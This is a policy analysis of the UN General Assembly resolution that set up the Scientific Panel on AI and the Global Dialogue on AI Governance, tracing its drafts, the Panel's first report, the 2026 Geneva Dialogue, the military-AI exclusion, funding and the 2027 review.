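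The resolution was little help to Ukraine. Paragraph 2 requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so after appointment. But a conflict of interest does not disqualify anyone. The Assembly did not say who should judge the disclosures or what should follow from them.

It also did not require anyone to publish them, whereas paragraph 11 calls for voluntary contributions "that are made public". Readers of the Panel's work are therefore entitled to know which companies paid for a delegate's travel, but have no such right to know about a Panel member's shareholdings.

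Rev. 2 of the resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Rev. 3 required disclosure but dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived" before "conflicts of interest", so a candidate might now leave out a connection they see as harmless.

Panel members serve "in their personal capacity", but their employers may still have an interest in the results. The resolution excludes only employees of the UN system. The Panel says its members include people with backgrounds in government, private companies and universities.

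Paragraphs 1 and 2 of the resolution address the Panel's independence from industry and from states, but they depend largely on members' honesty. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* went too far in arguing that neither the Panel's first report nor the documents on its organisation address this independence. It was right that governments appoint the members and decide when they must report.

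Both complaints arose because the Compact did not define "Independent". The word was enough to keep governments from approving the reports, but negotiators could not use it to decide whether an official, a banker or a company scientist could be a member.

### The Panel's first reports

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026. Guterres opened the meeting, according to CADE's *UN launches first independent scientific panel on artificial intelligence*. The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, in line with the rule that one must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio had also led the earlier international report on AI safety, which Pouget and colleagues wanted to keep connected to the Panel's assessment. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

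In paragraph 1(a) of the resolution, governments restored the annual report they had deleted from the Compact in July 2024. They also limited the Panel to synthesising and analysing "existing research", whereas the Compact would have allowed it to carry out original studies.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, 120 days after its members first met. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The members also wrote that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

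The report covers seven areas:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

This range follows from the Compact, in which governments asked for assessments of risks, opportunities and impacts without ranking them. They still disagreed about the ranking in 2026. China urged the Panel in February to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", while other governments, including those of the EU, asked above all for scientific excellence and independence. The Panel's members have to set the priorities themselves.

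No government had to approve the report. Under paragraph 1(d) of the resolution, the Panel's co-chairs may meet the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", so states can criticize the report but not edit it. States had only five days, including a weekend, to study it before the Dialogue opened on 6 July. The UN published the full report only in English and French, so delegations working in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish had just the executive summary in those languages.

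The thematic briefs may be as useful as the annual report. Governments had removed early warnings of new dangers from the Compact in May 2024, and the resolution does not require such warnings either. But the resolution lets the Panel write briefs "as it deems necessary", and the members plan to use them for "emerging or fast-moving issues". Under a strict reading, paragraph 1(a) makes the briefs part of the annual report. The Panel has taken a broader view and had started to publish them separately by November, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation.

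### From New York to Geneva and back

Governments had first planned to hold the Dialogue in New York in September 2025, alongside the General Assembly's high-level week. The final text kept only an "informal meeting to launch the Dialogue" from that plan and moved the first full Dialogue to Geneva in July 2026.

The delay made the Dialogue more useful because the Panel had a report to present by July 2026. In September 2025, the resolution was only a few weeks old and the Panel had no members.

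In paragraph 6 of the resolution, governments agreed to hold the Dialogue "back-to-back in the margins of" ITU's AI for Good Summit. Strictly, the two expressions conflict, because a back-to-back meeting comes just before or after another, while a meeting in the margins takes place during it. Using both let governments keep the Compact's wording and still have a two-day conference.

The Dialogue took place in Geneva in the same week as the AI for Good Summit and the annual forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The EEAS counted over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and 163 countries. The UN's page also gives 163 countries,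 which is probably the better number for official delegations. Over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations other than governments attended.

Either way, the dialogue was a large conference in its own right. The Compact's phrase limited when and where it could be held, but not its size. At least some participants benefited from the shared week, as expected. On the second day, a panellist speaking about what AI governance could learn from internet governance urged the audience to go on to the WSIS Forum.

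The original case for a UN role was that 118 countries had no part in seven prominent AI initiatives. If all 163 delegations in Geneva represented UN members, only 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of those 118 countries took part.

The negotiators also kept the Compact's phrase "all relevant stakeholders" in paragraph 4 of the resolution, without saying who decides which organisations are relevant. In practice, the organisers decide through the registration rules for each session. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates access for civil society as only partly open and warns organisations not to assume that a place at one Dialogue guarantees a place at the next.

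The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This gives the Panel ten months between reports instead of twelve. Because the Panel must present its annual report at the Dialogue, and the Dialogue must follow the forum's calendar, the forum's date now sets the Panel's deadline. Probably nobody intended this in 2024, when the Compact's clauses on the Panel and the Dialogue were not connected. The arrangement supports Tech Policy Press' complaint that the Panel works to a political calendar it does not control.

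### What governments discussed and what they produced

The Compact gave the Dialogue no purpose of its own. In paragraph 4 of the resolution, governments supplied seven subjects, which the organisers of the Geneva meeting combined into four groups:

1. the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
2. gaps in capacity between countries, together with open-source software, open data and open models
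3. safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the compatibility of different approaches to governance
4. human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

Safety and human rights were thus back on the Dialogue's agenda, after negotiators had cut them from the Compact's clause on the Dialogue in June 2024. But the resolution places all seven subjects under two development aims, achieving the SDGs and closing digital divides. A state that disliked a discussion of dangerous AI systems could argue that the discussion had little to do with either aim.

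The order reflects what the Group of 77 wanted. Rev. 2 of the resolution covered capacity only with the phrase "capacity gaps". After the group rejected that draft, Rev. 3 expanded the item to include computing power and skills, and added open-source software. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, Iraq, speaking for the group, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, according to the United Nations.

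The list does not include sharing information about serious AI incidents, which the Advisory Body had proposed for this forum. That subject was among the topics at the G7 summit that France hosted the same summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Delegations could raise it at the Dialogue under the topic of safe AI, but they are not required to.

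According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the programme gave the Panel's report one hour on the first morning, after the opening ceremony. Ministers and ambassadors then had two hours for statements, and a session with other stakeholders lasted one hour. In the afternoon, the discussions of AI's implications and of capacity gaps ran at the same time, so a country with a single delegate had to choose between them.

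The three legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! looked for a shared understanding of the problem in the delegations' statements. They did not find it in human rights, which Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries. Uruguay, which had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, mentioned human rights law when it spoke for itself. The scholars thought access to AI technology, along with the ability to govern it, was the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

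The Dialogue's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, were more hopeful. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of emerging convergence listed in their summary. The first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. The second is that large gaps in infrastructure, skills and computing power persist. The third is respect for human rights, particularly the protection of children. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

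These two accounts of human rights conflict less than they appear to, because a delegation can leave human rights out of its speech without opposing them, and few governments would speak against protecting children. The summary is the co-chairs' own text, which states did not negotiate, so it does not prove that states would accept its wording. The co-chairs also recorded differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

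The Dialogue has meanwhile gained a more practical task that was not in the resolution. In the outcome document of WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the information society summit, governments asked a working group of UN agencies to map AI training and fellowships, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. The agencies presented early results in Geneva, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. UNESCO's representative counted 623 initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body. Finding out how much UN agencies duplicate one another's work is a reasonable task for the Dialogue, which many critics expected to duplicate the work of other forums.

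### Military AI

The Compact decided only one subject in the table outright, military AI, through the limit to the "non-military domain" in paragraph 4. The 2025 negotiators could not easily have reopened that decision, but they changed what the limit applied to.

| Text (2025) | Wording of the limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rev. 2, 4 June | The Compact's actions are "to be undertaken in the non-military domain" | The Compact |
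| Rev. 3, 24 June | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military development or use | The resolution |
| Rev. 4 and final text | The resolution and the bodies' activities "are limited to the non-military domain" | The resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue |

Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) listed the explicit limit as an addition in Rev. 3, but Rev. 2 already included it in substance by repeating the Compact's words.

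The most important change came in Rev. 4. A resolution can leave weapons out of its own text while the bodies it creates discuss them later. Governments tried to prevent this by mentioning the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. They put the limit in the preamble, after the words "bearing in mind", rather than in the numbered paragraphs, so it guides how people should read the mandate but is not a separate prohibition.

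Governments still did not define "military". The final text excludes AI "for military purposes", so whether a system is excluded depends on its purpose. This does not settle how to treat models with both civilian and military uses. For example, it is unclear whether the Panel can study how a model helps someone attack a power grid, since either a criminal or an army might use it that way.

Guterres went beyond the Dialogue's non-military limit in the opening session of its first meeting. He warned that AI chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield and that "killer robots" were already the norm there, according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The limit applies to the Dialogue's activities, and a speech at its opening almost certainly counts as one. His example also shows why the limit is awkward, because the same chip can quickly move from civilian to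 military use.

Governments discuss military AI at the UN on a separate track. In 2026 the UN adopted a resolution on the subject from South Korea and the Netherlands for the third year running, according to the Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). South Korea will also co-chair the next Dialogue, so its diplomats will be working on both tracks.

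### Staff and money

The phrase "within the United Nations" meant that UN staff would support both bodies, but left open which staff. The obvious candidate was the new digital office, which already led the follow-up to the Compact. Member states were unwilling to give it the whole job, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. In paragraph 10 of the resolution, they told the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system instead, including the working group of agencies that deal with AI.

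The Dialogue has a joint secretariat of ITU, UNESCO, the UN's digital office and the Secretary-General's office. This draws on the expertise of all four and prevents any one of them from controlling the agenda. It may also make it harder to know whom to hold responsible, and ITU and UNESCO run AI events of their own.

The Assembly provided no new money, so anything beyond the UN's existing resources, including travel support for delegates from developing countries, has to come from voluntary contributions. The attendance that supports the Dialogue's claim to be universal therefore depends partly on contributions that donors can withdraw. Spain made an early offer in February 2026 to host the Panel's first meeting in person.

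Companies may also contribute to the Panel, which assesses their products. The resolution's only safeguard is that contributions should be public, a condition that first appeared in Rev. 3. This gap stems partly from the Compact, in which governments promised an independent panel without saying how they would pay for it. But an Assembly short of cash might well have chosen voluntary contributions even if the Compact had addressed funding.

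### The second Dialogue and the High-level review

On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs of the second Dialogue. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because paragraph 8 of the resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will go to the High-level review of the Compact in September 2027, four months after the Dialogue.

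This task is what remained of the Assembly resolution planned in Rev. 3. CADE called the last rewording of paragraph 8 the most significant change from Rev. 4. Besides giving the document a weaker name, the rewording replaced "negotiations" with "consultations". Stakeholders could have endorsed the declaration planned in Rev. 4, but the final paragraph only takes their contributions into account. It also moved the work from the co-facilitators of the High-level review to the co-chairs of the Dialogue, so different people will write the common understandings and run the review.

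This dispute goes back to the Compact, in which governments promised a Dialogue without saying what it should produce. States that wanted rules and states that wanted only discussion could both accept paragraph 56(b). The 2025 resolution did not fully settle the matter. "Common understandings" could mean a substantive negotiated statement or just phrases that everyone has already accepted elsewhere.

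In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij expected the months between the two meetings to decide which it would be. He saw the UN's universal membership as both its source of legitimacy and its greatest difficulty, since a text that every country can accept tends towards the lowest common denominator. The four areas of convergence from Geneva are a fair starting point, but they support his concern because a government could agree with all of them without changing anything.

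The review will also consider the Panel and the Dialogue. The Compact set the date of the review but did not specify what would happen to either body there. Under Rev. 2 of the resolution, both "shall be reviewed". From Rev. 3 on, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the "continuation of the terms of reference".

The resolution does not make entirely clear what happens if the Assembly decides nothing. It sets no end date for either body and provides for a Dialogue every year, so the natural reading is that both carry on. But the word "continuation" could also imply that a fresh decision is needed. Where the Dialogue would meet after 2027 is less certain, because the resolution names host events only for 2026 and 2027.

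The timing gives governments limited evidence for judging the Panel. By September 2027 its members will be 19 months into their terms and should have published the preliminary report, one full annual report and some briefs. Even a favourable review would not secure the Panel for long, because all 40 terms end on the same day in February 2029 and the resolution does not say whether members can serve again. The Assembly will then need another list of names, and any state can ask for another vote.
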